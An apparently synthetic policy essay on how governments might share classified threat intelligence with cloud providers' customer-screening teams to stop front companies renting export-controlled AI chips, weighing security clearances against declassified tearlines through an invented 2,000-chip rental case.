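# Passing classified threat intelligence to cloud providers for customer screening

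## What cloud screening teams decide and what governments know that they do not

Cloud providers rent out computing power over the internet. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips wired together, and since few developers can afford their own data centre, most rent. The United States has restricted exports of its most capable AI chips to China since October 2022, arguing that they could strengthen a rival's military. A company that cannot buy the chips can try to rent them instead. Whether it succeeds depends largely on the provider's screening team, the private employees who check customers before and during service and can refuse, limit or close an account.

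Governments sometimes know things about a customer that the screening team does not. Their agencies produce threat intelligence, which is assessed information about who intends harm, by what means and through which companies, people or networks. Some of it concerns AI-seeking adversaries, meaning foreign states, companies or groups trying to obtain computing power or AI models that the law denies them or that they would use to do harm. Agencies classify much of this material because disclosing it would damage national security. The law restricts classified material to vetted people who need it for their work, and screening staff are rarely among them. The policy problem is whether an agency can share what it knows with a screening team, in a form the team can use, without losing the source.

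### How a provider screens an order for 2,000 chips

The running example is an invented case in which a two-month-old trading company in a third country asks a US cloud provider to rent it 2,000 AI chips for three months. The company is a front company, a firm that hides who is really buying or using a service. A barred firm, one that may not obtain such chips without a US licence, secretly controls it.

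The invented order comes to about 4.3 million chip-hours, which is too large to buy through a web form with a credit card, so someone at the provider will look at it. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that chips are scarce enough that customers have to request thousands of them in advance, and that the largest deals usually involve a sales team, which already wants to know that the customer can pay.

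What that person does next varies by provider. The fullest public blueprint is Egan and Heim's proposal that the US government require compute providers to run know-your-customer checks, modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering checks. To establish a customer's identity, the provider first collects proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number, and the names of directors and senior managers. It then collects the names, birth dates, nationalities and identification numbers of all beneficial owners, meaning anyone who holds at least 25 percent of the company or exercises substantial control over it, and compares them with government registries. It looks at where the customer's money comes from, and asks what the chips are for in general terms and whether the customer plans to sublet them. It also checks the names against public lists, chiefly the Treasury's list of sanctioned persons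 and the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology.

The hypothetical trading company passes most of these checks. Its incorporation papers are genuine. On paper, two local residents each own half of it, and they pay from an account at a local bank. They tell the salesperson they want to train a customer-service model for regional retailers. No name matches any list, because the barred firm picked people who aren't on one. The remaining reason for suspicion is that a two-month-old trading company has no obvious use for 2,000 AI chips. An experienced screener would ask for the company's accounts, its contracts with the retailers, and a call with its engineers, but a provider with idle chips and a sales target might accept the deposit without asking for any of these.

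If the provider accepts the customer, screening turns into monitoring. The provider already counts chip-hours for billing and knows how the customer wanted the chips networked. Egan and Heim propose that it also watch for use that outgrows the stated project, log-ins from countries of concern and large data transfers to those countries. Monitoring is useful because a provider can cut off a rented chip at any moment, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export. Heim and Egan (2023) made this their main argument for treating cloud access differently from hardware in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department later the same year. Intelligence that arrives in week five of the hypothetical rental is late, but the provider can still block the remaining eight weeks of use.

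US providers have no general duty to identify their cloud customers. The Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule in January 2024 that would make providers verify their foreign customers, but it is still only a proposal. A narrower rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and chip exporters to examine who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

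Under the November rule, an exporter or data-centre operator needs a chip licence when it has "knowledge" that chips abroad will supply significant computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A client alert, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, for years the standard AI chip, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. The invented order totals nearly 32 million. Serving the trading company from an overseas data centre therefore requires a licence if somebody at the provider knows who the parent is. US export rules treat awareness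 of a high probability as knowledge, so a provider that avoids finding out has a poor defence. The position is different if an honest check finds nothing, as may well happen with this customer.

Egan and Heim's scheme would have applied less scrutiny to the same order. They wanted the intensive checks to start at about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, and in their later comment they endorsed a threshold of 10^26 operations from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Running at full capacity for 90 days, 2,000 H100s perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, less than a sixth of that threshold, so the invented company would have stayed below it. Heim and Egan did foresee customers clustering below the threshold, and proposed that providers report regional totals twice a year and share information about anyone approaching it. The regional totals would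 not identify a single three-month rental.

### What the screening team cannot see

The largest gap is in what teams know about ownership. A team learns who owns a customer from the customer, and then from registries that record what owners chose to file. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US ownership registry would help, but it covered only companies registered in the United States, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted those formed there. They also conceded that determined buyers would go on hiding behind shell companies. Front companies exist to conceal a parent's ownership, which can now determine whether an export needs a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains May 2026 guidance in which the Bureau confirmed that exporting advanced chips to a firm with a Chinese ultimate parent needs a licence wherever the firm itself is located.

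End use is nearly as hard to determine. A provider sees how much computation a customer uses but very little of what the customer computes. Contracts promise privacy, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. Even training a model is hard to distinguish from running a finished one from outside, because both use a lot of computation. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected that providers would have to rely on customers' own reports for much of what the government wanted to know about their models. If a military laboratory sends its jobs through the invented trading company, the screening team sees only that the chips are in use and the invoice has been paid.

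A barred firm could set up five trading companies and send each to a different cloud provider, so that every provider sees only one mid-sized order. Bank customers similarly broke their deposits into smaller ones when US law made banks report cash transactions above $10,000, a practice known as structuring. Providers could detect split orders by comparing customer records, but antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other, so Egan and Heim suggest cryptographic matching that reveals only the customers two firms have in common. That matching would miss five front companies with different names and directors. Splitting the order does make the chips less useful for a big training run, since developers prefer one large, tightly connected cluster for that. Scattered chips are better suited to running models or to many small jobs.

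Chinese companies already seek this kind of access to chips. The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the Entity List since 2019, was renting access to Nvidia A100 chips. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips (about 300 more than in the invented order) to Indonesia. The telecoms company Indosat had bought them, and they were intended for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up.

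These cases are weaker evidence for sharing classified intelligence than they first appear. INF Tech was not hiding behind a front company, and a web search would have placed it in Shanghai. It had no need to hide, because the Bureau took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside export rules, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Morrison Foerster notes that the Bureau now makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of some earlier deployments. The cases do establish that Chinese firms want to rent chips in quantity and will go abroad for them. Under the November rule, an Indonesian arrangement of that size needs a licence, so a tenant that could once rent under its own name now has a reason to use another. Front companies should therefore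 matter more in future than they did in the cases on record.

In most proposals for closing the gap, information goes only from the provider to the government. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a story from the news agency IANS, describes the Cloud Security Act, a June 2026 bill that would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Egan and Heim's scheme likewise has providers report customers who fit a high-risk profile. Both depend on the provider noticing a problem. Egan and Heim add that the government might investigate large customers itself, using intelligence if necessary, and order a provider to stop serving one that breaks the rules. They don't say what the screening team would learn before such an order.

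### Why the useful part is secret

The United States classifies information by how much harm its disclosure could do. Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order that governs classification, disclosing Confidential information could cause damage to national security, disclosing Secret information could cause serious damage, and disclosing Top Secret information could cause "exceptionally grave damage". To read classified information, a person must sign a non-disclosure agreement and hold a personnel clearance, which is a government finding that this named individual may see information up to a given level. The person must also have a "need to know", meaning that a particular task requires that particular item, so a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret file. Agencies keep their most sensitive reporting in compartments with separate access lists, and people may read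 it only in an accredited secure room, the strictest kind of which is called a SCIF.

The secret is usually how an agency learned a fact, though outsiders tend to assume it is the fact itself. The barred firm already knows that it controls the trading company. But the agency may have learned this from an accountant inside the firm, an intercepted call, or an allied service that made secrecy a condition. These informants, intercepts and techniques are the agency's sources and methods, and they will produce further reports only as long as the target does not suspect them. If only four people knew who owned the trading company, and the provider turns the company away a week after they last discussed it, the firm can narrow its search for the leak to those four.

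Removing the source from an intelligence report does not always make it safe to use, because refusing a customer can reveal as much as the report itself. The risk depends on how many other reasons the provider could plausibly have for refusing. A provider that turns down two-month-old trading companies every day can turn down one named in a report without revealing the intelligence.

### What a screener could do with each kind of intelligence

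Intelligence about ownership is the most decisive. If an agency tells the screening team that the two local shareholders are stand-ins for a barred firm, the team can refuse the order and search its records for other accounts with the same directors, addresses or lawyers. The team also then has "knowledge" under the November rule, so it could no longer claim ignorance if it accepted the order. But it usually cannot check the claim and has only the agency's word for it, and the customer will want to know why the order was refused.

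Reports about end use cover activity that the provider's own monitoring cannot detect. An agency might know that a military laboratory has booked time on the trading company's chips. Even if the ownership papers were accurate, a screener could act on that by demanding evidence of the retail project, capping the order or requiring a licence first. But these reports often describe plans, which can change. A customer that intends to serve a military laboratory in March may look, and be, entirely commercial in January.

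Network infrastructure means the internet addresses, servers and domain names that an adversary works from. These make good indicators, which are specific, checkable signs of a threat. A provider can check one against every customer's log-in records in minutes, without any judgement, and so may find accounts that the agency never knew about. But these indicators go out of date quickly, because the barred firm can change an address in an afternoon. A commercial privacy service may also put hundreds of harmless users behind the same address as the firm.

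Payment routes last longer. Opening a bank account for a front company takes time, documents and a person willing to sign, so a network of fronts tends to reuse accounts, cards and intermediaries. A screening team given one account number can search its billing records for it and connect customers who share nothing else. In the five-cloud scheme, an account number may be the best single clue, if all five providers receive it. The method fails when customers buy through a reseller, because the provider then sees only the reseller's payments.

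Intent is the vaguest of these and the hardest to act on. An agency may learn that the barred firm has told its managers to find 10,000 chips abroad before spring, but not which companies it will use to get them. That gives a screening team no names to check, but the team could still ask harder questions of new companies from the likely countries, or hold orders above a certain size for a second review. This would catch more fronts, but it would also inconvenience many honest foreign start-ups.

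A report on the invented trading company could therefore be very useful to the provider or barely useful, depending on what it contains. A clerk can search for an account number, but an analyst would need to interpret a paragraph about a rival's intentions and talk it through with someone.

### Four positions and three questions

People who want this intelligence to reach screening teams disagree about how to share it. Some would give security clearances to a few trusted provider employees so that they can read the reports themselves. Others would have agencies remove the secrets and send every provider lists of indicators along with tearlines, which are versions of a classified report that people with a lower clearance or none may read. The recipients would include neoclouds, the newer and usually smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. A third group favors standing partnerships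 in which named people on both sides work together continuously, and cites the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run with companies since 2021. A fourth group would have the government keep the secret list. Providers would either submit a customer and get back an answer, or use sealed matching, which compares the secret list with a customer list without letting either side read the other's entries.

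They disagree on three questions. Would the provider learn anything about the trading company that it could not get from public records, commercial databases or its own logs? Would it learn this before the barred firm finished its three months of using the chips? And could the screening team act on the information without exposing the source or turning away an innocent company?

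## The case for giving provider staff security clearances

The most direct way to get classified intelligence to a screening team is to clear someone on the team to read it. Nobody would have to rewrite reports for an uncleared audience, and the cleared team member could ask questions about them.

### What the full report adds

Suppose an agency sends the provider a one-line warning that the invented trading company may have links to a barred firm. An experienced screener already suspected this, but she doesn't know how much weight to give the warning. She would find that information in the full report. US intelligence agencies follow a common standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, under which analysts describe how credible their sources are, state how confident they are, separate evidence from inference and consider other explanations. An agency writing for uncleared readers has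 good reason to cut these passages, because they point towards the source.

The right response to the trading company depends on what those passages contain. If the barred firm's own accountant has described paying the two shareholders for the use of their names, the provider should refuse the order. If the claim is second-hand gossip from a rival trader, it would be fairer for the provider to hold the order and ask for the company's accounts. The provider could receive the same one-line warning in either case.

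A cleared employee also brings knowledge of the provider's customers. The agency may know who owns the trading company, but it has not seen the provider's records. An employee who reads a lawyer's name in the intelligence report might remember that the same lawyer registered two other customers last spring. An analyst compiling a list of indicators would have had no reason to include the lawyer, since nothing in the government's information made him look important. This is probably the best argument for clearances, and it applies most to vague intelligence about intent.

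Hersman (2026), a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that works against weapons of mass destruction, makes a related case for AI companies in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. She proposes an "AI Threat Fusion Center" where cleared company staff and intelligence analysts would work from the same classified material. She argues that companies need government intelligence to ground theoretical risks in real data, and that existing bodies lack the legal authority, classified computers and cleared people to supply it.

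Hersman's main concern is that someone will use AI models to develop biological or other weapons, and her argument applies only partly to renting out chips. A developer that learns what foreign weapons programmes are looking for can adjust its filters without any particular user noticing, whereas a cloud provider has to refuse or cut off a named customer, who will notice. Staff who screen customers need context as much as AI developers do, but they take a bigger risk when they act on it.

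### Who has asked for clearances

In a March 2025 submission to the White House on its AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) recommended classified and unclassified channels for sharing threat intelligence between leading AI developers and the intelligence agencies, along with faster security clearances for people in the industry. Anthropic presented both as ways to protect AI developers from theft. The channels were also meant to carry observations of foreign actors misusing models, which is closer to customer screening because the people misusing a model are usually its customers. Anthropic did not request anything for cloud providers' screening teams.

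The October 2024 *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) gives less support for clearing provider staff than its subject suggests. It mentions faster clearances once, as a way to hire AI specialists into government. On foreign spying, the published text promises companies "appropriate Government assistance" where necessary. SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted a more generous White House description, which said agencies would give AI developers timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information. A classified annex may have gone further.

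President Trump rescinded that memorandum on 5 June 2026. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), directed the Departments of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop partnerships with willing companies within 120 days (by 3 October). The partnerships are meant to protect advanced AI, including from malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. They "may include" sharing threat intelligence and helping with personnel vetting. The vetting help could be limited to helping a company check its own staff for spies, without giving them clearances.

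Congress is considering a firmer arrangement. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a three-year pilot in which the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would help share intelligence with frontier AI developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft might qualify because they build models as well as rent out chips, but going by the committee's summary, a neocloud that only rents out chips would not.

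All of these proposals concern AI developers and the theft or misuse of their models. Giving clearances to the cloud provider staff who decide whether to rent 2,000 chips to a trading company would extend these proposals, and supporters would have to argue for it separately.

### How a contractor's employee gets access

Most company staff who hold clearances got them through the National Industrial Security Program, the government's system for firms that do classified work under contract. *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* (Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) explains how a company enters the program. The company needs a sponsor, either a government agency or a contractor that already has clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs the program for the Department of War and 35 other agencies, then examines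 the company's structure, business integrity and foreign ties.

The company must file a certificate of its foreign interests, known as the SF-328, so that the agency can judge whether foreigners own, control or influence it to a degree that conflicts with the national interest. A company with foreign investors can often still satisfy the agency by keeping them away from the classified work, for instance by putting that work under a board of US citizens. Key managers must obtain clearances too. A company that passes gets a facility clearance, a government finding that it may receive and hold classified information.

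The employee goes through her own investigation, which takes months. She fills in a long questionnaire about her relatives abroad, debts, drug use and past jobs. Investigators check her answers against records and interview people who know her, and an official decides whether to trust her. After she signs the non-disclosure agreement, an agency must still agree that she has a need to know and, for compartmented material, formally brief her.

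Once cleared, an employee needs an approved place to read classified material. A company without a secure room can hold what Burkhart and colleagues call a "non-possessing" facility clearance, and its staff read the material at a government site or in another contractor's cleared building. The Department of War announced in September 2026 that it would build about 50 mobile secure rooms (SCIFs) and place them around the country, partly to spare small suppliers the cost of their own. These would help a provider that has a facility clearance but nowhere to read the material. They don't replace the clearance, and it is unclear whether companies will have to pay to use them.

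A cloud provider's first difficulty is finding a sponsor. Agencies sponsor companies that need classified information to carry out a contract, and no agency has publicly hired a cloud company to screen the company's own commercial customers. A provider with another classified contract already has a sponsor and a facility clearance, so asking to clear two or three screening staff is a much smaller request. It would still have to persuade the agency that those staff need the intelligence.

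Hiring former intelligence staff may shorten the wait for a clearance, because an agency can sometimes reactivate a recent one instead of starting again. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that AI companies are paying such people as much as $500,000. Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. The December 2025 intelligence law also has a section on reforming lapsed clearances (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2025). But the new recruits' job is to protect their employers' secrets, so a provider would have to give people like them a say in screening customers.

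### The route for infrastructure companies

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) offers another route to a clearance for employees of companies that run critical infrastructure and have no classified contract. Its private-sector programme clears individuals and does not require the company to hold a facility clearance. A government official nominates an employee, the government investigates her, and she usually receives a Secret clearance. She reads or hears the classified material in a government building. The US government counts information technology as a critical infrastructure sector, so a cloud provider can in principle propose an employee for nomination.

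This programme exists for people who protect their own company's assets, so a customer screener doesn't fit it well. The trading company wants to pay for chips and use them as advertised, which isn't an attack on the provider, and any harm would fall on the country. An official could reasonably decide that the head of network security qualifies but the head of customer screening does not.

The programme has already confused both transport companies and DHS officials. *Surface Transportation Threats* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, drew on interviews with DHS officials and with railway, public transport and pipeline organisations. Some of them misunderstood which part of DHS starts an application, whether there is a limit on how many people each part will sponsor, and which kinds of employee are eligible. This confusion existed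 even though Congress had told DHS in the 2022 defence act to make the application process available to these companies.

Progress since then has been uneven. GAO records that the Transportation Security Administration had written procedures and a fact sheet by July 2025. The DHS intelligence office was still reviewing its draft procedures in June 2025. CISA, the part of DHS that deals with the technology sector, emailed a fact sheet to staff once, and GAO pointed out that people who joined later might never see it. This suggests that a neocloud's compliance officer who called DHS today might get different answers from different offices. Better paperwork could fix these problems, so they are only a weak argument against clearances in principle.

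Clearances may be an obstacle for more than cloud providers. *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local threat intelligence*, a CyberScoop news report, describes a bill that would have GAO study how much clearances hinder sharing cyber threat information with states and cities.

### Knowing something and not being free to act on it

Suppose the provider's cleared employee reads that a barred firm controls the trading company. The manager who approves large orders has no clearance, so she can't tell him what she read. If she broke her non-disclosure agreement, she could lose her job and be prosecuted. If she asks him to refuse the order, he will want a reason for the file, the sales team will ask what has changed, and the lawyers will look for contractual grounds for refusing. If she insists without giving a reason, her colleagues can guess that she is acting on classified intelligence.

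Even investigating is awkward. The report might name four more trading companies in the same network. If an employee types those names into the provider's ordinary customer database, she has put classified information on an unclassified computer, which is a security breach even if no one else sees it.

A clearance could also create a legal problem for the provider. Under the November export rule, whether the provider needs a licence can depend on what it knows about the trading company's parent. US courts often treat what an employee learns on the job as something the company knows. The provider might therefore need a licence from the moment she reads the report, even though the colleagues who apply for licences don't know anything has changed. The rule is only weeks old, and nobody has tested this in court. A prosecutor would be reluctant to bring such a case, since the main evidence would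 be the classified report, but a provider's lawyer would still worry about the risk before letting anyone attend briefings.

The simplest solution is to clear the person who decides whether to accept an order. A provider has few senior staff who handle orders for 2,000 chips, and it could let one of them refuse any large order without giving reasons. This works well for the trading company's order. The cleared employee reads the report, refuses the order, and truthfully tells colleagues that a two-month-old company with no technical staff does not meet the provider's standards. It works less well in week five of the rental, when she would have to cut off a paying customer whose behaviour had not changed. And if the barred firm splits its order into five orders of 400 chips, junior staff who never speak to her may make the decisions.

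Alternatively, the agency could attach to the report some wording that the cleared reader is free to repeat. Hersman asks for such tearlines, and for agencies to lower the classification of material as it ages. For screening, the wording need not contain any intelligence. It might only tell the provider to obtain signed contracts from three of the retailers before approving the order. An uncleared manager can do this, and the trading company, which has no retailers, will struggle to comply. A well-prepared front would forge the contracts, and because the manager doesn't know why he asked for them, he would probably accept the forgeries unless his cleared colleague saw them too.

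The Commerce Department has a stronger version of this tool. It can tell a company in writing that a particular transaction needs a licence, as it did with Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China in August 2022. A letter about the trading company would give the manager a lawful reason to stop the order without revealing what the agency knows. The manager would still learn that the government is interested in this customer, and the customer may soon work that out too.

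Agencies can also brief an uncleared person once, on one subject, under a temporary clearance. In May 2013 Reuters reported that the FBI had given scores of bank executives one-day clearances and brought them into more than 40 of its field offices for a classified video conference about who was behind a long series of attacks on bank websites. Hersman wants similar "one-time read-ons" to supplement a small core of permanently cleared experts.

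A one-day briefing would suit the trading company's order if the agency knew which provider the company had approached. The agency could show the file to that provider's head of compliance and answer her questions, and she could then refuse the order. An agency with a source inside the barred firm might know which provider to brief. One that knew only that the firm was looking for chips would have to brief every large provider, and each extra person briefed is another possible leak. The banks had an easier task because they already knew that someone was attacking them and didn't have to turn away a customer.

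The government could also send cleared staff to work at the companies. Hersman suggests liaison posts and temporary exchanges. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would also create a fellowship for intelligence employees to gain experience at technology companies before returning to their agencies. A visiting officer would already have a clearance and some sense of what agencies can safely say. But she would have even less authority over the provider's sales than its own compliance staff, and she would have to deal with the same uncleared manager.

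The objection narrows the case for clearances but does not defeat it. Clearances can work when a senior person decides on a large, unusual order before service begins, especially if the provider has ordinary reasons to refuse it. Most screening decisions, however, involve smaller orders and more junior staff.

### Which providers could take part

Giving provider staff clearances would build on classified work that the biggest cloud companies already do. Amazon has run a cloud for the CIA since 2014, and Microsoft, Google and Oracle also sell classified services. Amazon is still expanding this work. On 30 June 2026, the US nuclear weapons agency, NNSA (2026), announced a cloud environment, built with Amazon, for information classified as Secret/Restricted Data, the category that covers nuclear weapons design. Konkel (2026) reported the same day in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's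 classified workloads* that Amazon was opening a service for companies' own classified work.

Companies like these have facility clearances, secure rooms and many cleared employees. Those employees mostly build and run systems for government customers. Working at the same company as the commercial screening team doesn't entitle them to read intelligence about its customers or pass it on to the team. The provider would still have to find sponsors for its screeners' clearances, though its existing facility clearances and secure rooms would help.

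A provider could also receive the intelligence in a classified cloud region. Security rules make it much easier to move data into a classified system than out of one. Every night the provider could copy its list of large customers into the region. Cleared staff could then search the list for the four extra trading companies without typing a secret name into an ordinary computer, and only the result would have to leave the region. No provider is publicly known to do this. The provider would need government permission to use the region for its own screening, and its commercial customers might dislike having their records copied there. The manager outside the region would still need wording he could act on.

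Neoclouds are further behind. CoreWeave, the best known, announced in July 2026 that it was working with Leidos, a large defence and intelligence contractor, on AI services for US intelligence and military agencies. CoreWeave (2026) says it plans to offer its cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centres, with Leidos leading on secure architecture and supporting accreditation. In *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, Constantin (2026) says the main constraint is clearance rather than chips, and that Leidos will handle the parts a commercial cloud provider cannot.

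This changes little for customer screening so far. The announcement covers what the two companies intend to build for the government and does not mention screening commercial customers. CoreWeave says the computing capacity will depend on agencies' needs and federal funding. CoreWeave gains a reason to employ more cleared staff and a partner of the kind that can sponsor a facility clearance. In a few years, its screening team might be where Amazon's is now. A neocloud that doesn't want government work would have neither advantage.

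The citizenship requirement excludes many more people. Hersman expects the cleared population to stay small and limited to US citizens, and thinks it unrealistic to share sensitive material across companies that employ many non-citizens. A global provider may well have screening staff in Ireland, India or Singapore, close to the customers they check. Foreign-based neoclouds such as Nebius in Amsterdam and Nscale in London could at most seek clearance for a US subsidiary. The invented trading company is in a third country, so the staff most likely to screen it are especially unlikely to hold a US clearance.

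Providers advertise their classified business in press releases, so a barred firm can easily see which ones probably have cleared staff and rent from the others. Relying on scattered or lower-quality chips would inconvenience the firm, which the government might count as a partial success. But clearing staff at four or five companies would push some of this business towards providers with weaker checks.

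A provider that joins also depends on the government's favour. Less than a year after Anthropic asked for faster clearances, it fell out with the Pentagon. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* recounts that Hegseth was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. Negotiations had stalled because Anthropic would not allow its model to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The statement does not mention clearances, but a provider whose access rests on a government contract could lose that access in a dispute unrelated to its customers.

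The White House seems to have recognized the difficulty. In its June memorandum, it tells agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its AI policy, but lists threat-intelligence sharing among the possible grounds for an exception of up to one year.

### Canada's alternative

Until 2024 the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) could tell companies and universities little beyond general, unclassified warnings. In June 2024 Canada's Parliament passed a law against foreign interference that lets CSIS disclose information to any person or organisation to build resilience against threats to the country's security. US agency heads have a much narrower power. They may disclose classified information to uncleared people in an emergency, to respond to an imminent threat to life or in defence of the homeland, and a three-month chip rental is unlikely to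 qualify.

Under the Canadian power, CSIS may disclose only information it has already given to a federal department whose work the information concerns. It may not disclose personal information about a Canadian citizen, a permanent resident or anyone else in Canada, or name a Canadian company, unless that person or company is the recipient. A separate provision allows wider disclosure if the responsible minister considers it essential in the public interest.

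CSIS could therefore tell a cloud provider in Montreal that the invented trading company is a front, and name its two shareholders, because all three are foreign. If the barred firm set up its front in Toronto, CSIS would need the minister's approval to name it, so a barred firm that knew the law would have a reason to incorporate its front in Canada.

The Canadian approach avoids most of the problem of uncleared managers because CSIS can speak to the manager who makes the decision, but it does not make the source any safer. The law permits disclosure without requiring it, so CSIS must still decide for each report how much it can safely tell someone it has not vetted.

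## The case for removing the secrets and sharing widely

An agency can remove the secrets from a report instead of vetting its readers. To stop the hypothetical order for 2,000 chips, a screener needs the trading company's name or the number of the bank account that pays its bills, but not the identity of the accountant who provided the information. If the agency can remove all traces of the accountant and keep the company name or account number, it can send the report to anyone, without a background investigation or secure room.

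### One warning for every provider

The main advantage of an unclassified warning is that it can reach neoclouds, resellers, foreign-owned providers, and screening staff in Ireland or Singapore who couldn't hold a US clearance. Clearances would cover a handful of large US companies, and a barred firm could go to another provider. If the warning were shared widely, the firm would struggle to find a provider that hadn't heard of its front company.

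An unclassified warning is also easier for a provider to use internally. The screener can enter the barred firm's name in the ordinary customer database, tell the manager who approves large orders, and record the reason in the file. Software can check the name against every new order, including small ones that senior staff don't review. If the firm splits its order among five front companies, each using a different provider, and the agency knows all five, junior staff at each provider can refuse the order.

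Publication also puts pressure on providers that would rather not ask questions. A provider with idle chips might persuade itself that a two-month-old trading company is probably fine, but it could hardly claim ignorance under the November export rule after the government had publicly named the company as a front.

Governments have long shared intelligence with the secrets removed, through their lists of sanctioned people and restricted companies. As Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) points out, additions to the Entity List and sanctions designations rest on undisclosed evidence that often includes classified intelligence. The public gets a name and a short explanation. Companies check customers against these lists every day without knowing the secret evidence behind a listing.

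Publishing a name doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In May 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Funnull, a company that hosted scam investment websites, and its administrator, Lizhi Liu. The security company Silent Push later reported, in *Numerous Western Companies May Still Need to Ban FUNNULL Admin Accounts*, that Liu still had accounts at many major Western services. Silent Push sells threat intelligence, so it benefits from showing what other companies miss. But the case suggests that screeners need more than a name. Liu also went by "Steve", and an email address or a payment card would have been easier to match.

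### How a secret report becomes shareable

Sometimes an agency has little to remove. Executive Order 13526 requires officials to mark each paragraph of a classified document with its own classification level, and some paragraphs are unclassified. The agency can send those to cloud providers.

The useful fact and the secret are often in the same sentence, so an analyst has to write a tearline, a separate passage that gives the substance without the source. The name comes from paper reports with a line across the page, where an officer could tear off the text below the line and hand it over. Analysts now write tearlines under a 2012 policy called Intelligence Community Directive 209. The full report stays classified. A tearline can also be classified, at a lower level than the original, so a provider without cleared staff needs one that the agency has written to be fully unclassified.

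The agency can also downgrade or declassify the original report. Downgrading lowers its classification, for example from Top Secret to Secret, which helps some cleared contractors but not an uncleared screener. Declassification removes the restriction. The executive order gives both powers to the official who classified the information, that official's successor or supervisor, and anyone to whom the agency head has delegated them. The Director of National Intelligence can also declassify material about sources and methods after consulting the agency that produced it.

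This leaves the decision largely with the agency that owns the source, even when a different agency wants to send the warning. If the CIA recruited the barred firm's accountant and the Commerce Department wants to alert cloud providers, Commerce has to ask the CIA. Many intelligence reports are marked ORCON ("originator controlled"), which means recipients can't pass on even an extract without permission. If an allied service recruited the accountant, the ally would have to agree as well.

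The incentives at this step favour caution. If the barred firm caught the accountant, the CIA would lose a source and the accountant might lose much more, while the Commerce Department and the providers would get most of the benefit of the warning. An officer who refuses a request probably won't have to answer for the chips a front company rents afterwards. Supporters of wide sharing therefore need a way to get agencies to approve requests, as well as a way to edit the secrets out of reports.

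### The trading company's tearline

An invented report on the trading company might contain this passage, classified Secret:

> An accountant at the barred firm says the firm pays two local residents to pose as the trading company's owners. The firm has told them to rent 2,000 AI chips from a US provider by the end of March. They will pay from an account that also serves four other companies.

Assume that the report goes on to give the account number and name the four other companies. The unclassified tearline might read:

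> The trading company may be acting for a Chinese firm that needs a US licence to obtain advanced AI chips. Providers should confirm its ownership and the purpose of any large order.

The tearline includes the name, which is enough to put the order on hold. It leaves out the accountant, as the agency intended, but he was the reason to believe the claim. Without that evidence, the screener would probably ask for more documents, whereas the full report would justify refusing the order outright.

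Losing the account number matters more, because a provider could have used it to find any of the four other companies among its customers. The agency dropped it because few people outside the bank know that one account serves all five companies, so a warning that mentioned it would point towards the firm's finance department. It also dropped the deadline and the number of chips for the same reason, but losing them matters less because the provider will see the size of the order anyway.

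The agency might recover some of this by finding the same facts in public sources. Once its analysts know the five companies are connected, they can search public company registers for a lawyer or an address that all five share. If they find one, the tearline can name all five and cite the registers, and the barred firm will have less reason to suspect its own staff. This takes more work than deleting a sentence, and it fails if the firm has registered the five companies with no details in common.

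How much a tearline loses depends on the kind of intelligence. A company's name or an internet address loses little in editing, because many people could have come across it. A report about intent loses much more, because a version that is safe to publish, such as "A Chinese firm wants chips abroad," gives a screener almost no useful information.

### How far a recipient may pass it on

An unclassified warning need not be a public one. Cyber-defence teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels with which a sender shows how far recipients may pass something on. An international association called the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains it. The current version has five labels:

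- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT lets recipients tell colleagues in their own organisation who need to know.
- TLP:AMBER also lets them tell clients who need to know.
- TLP:GREEN lets them tell their wider community, though not through public channels.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.
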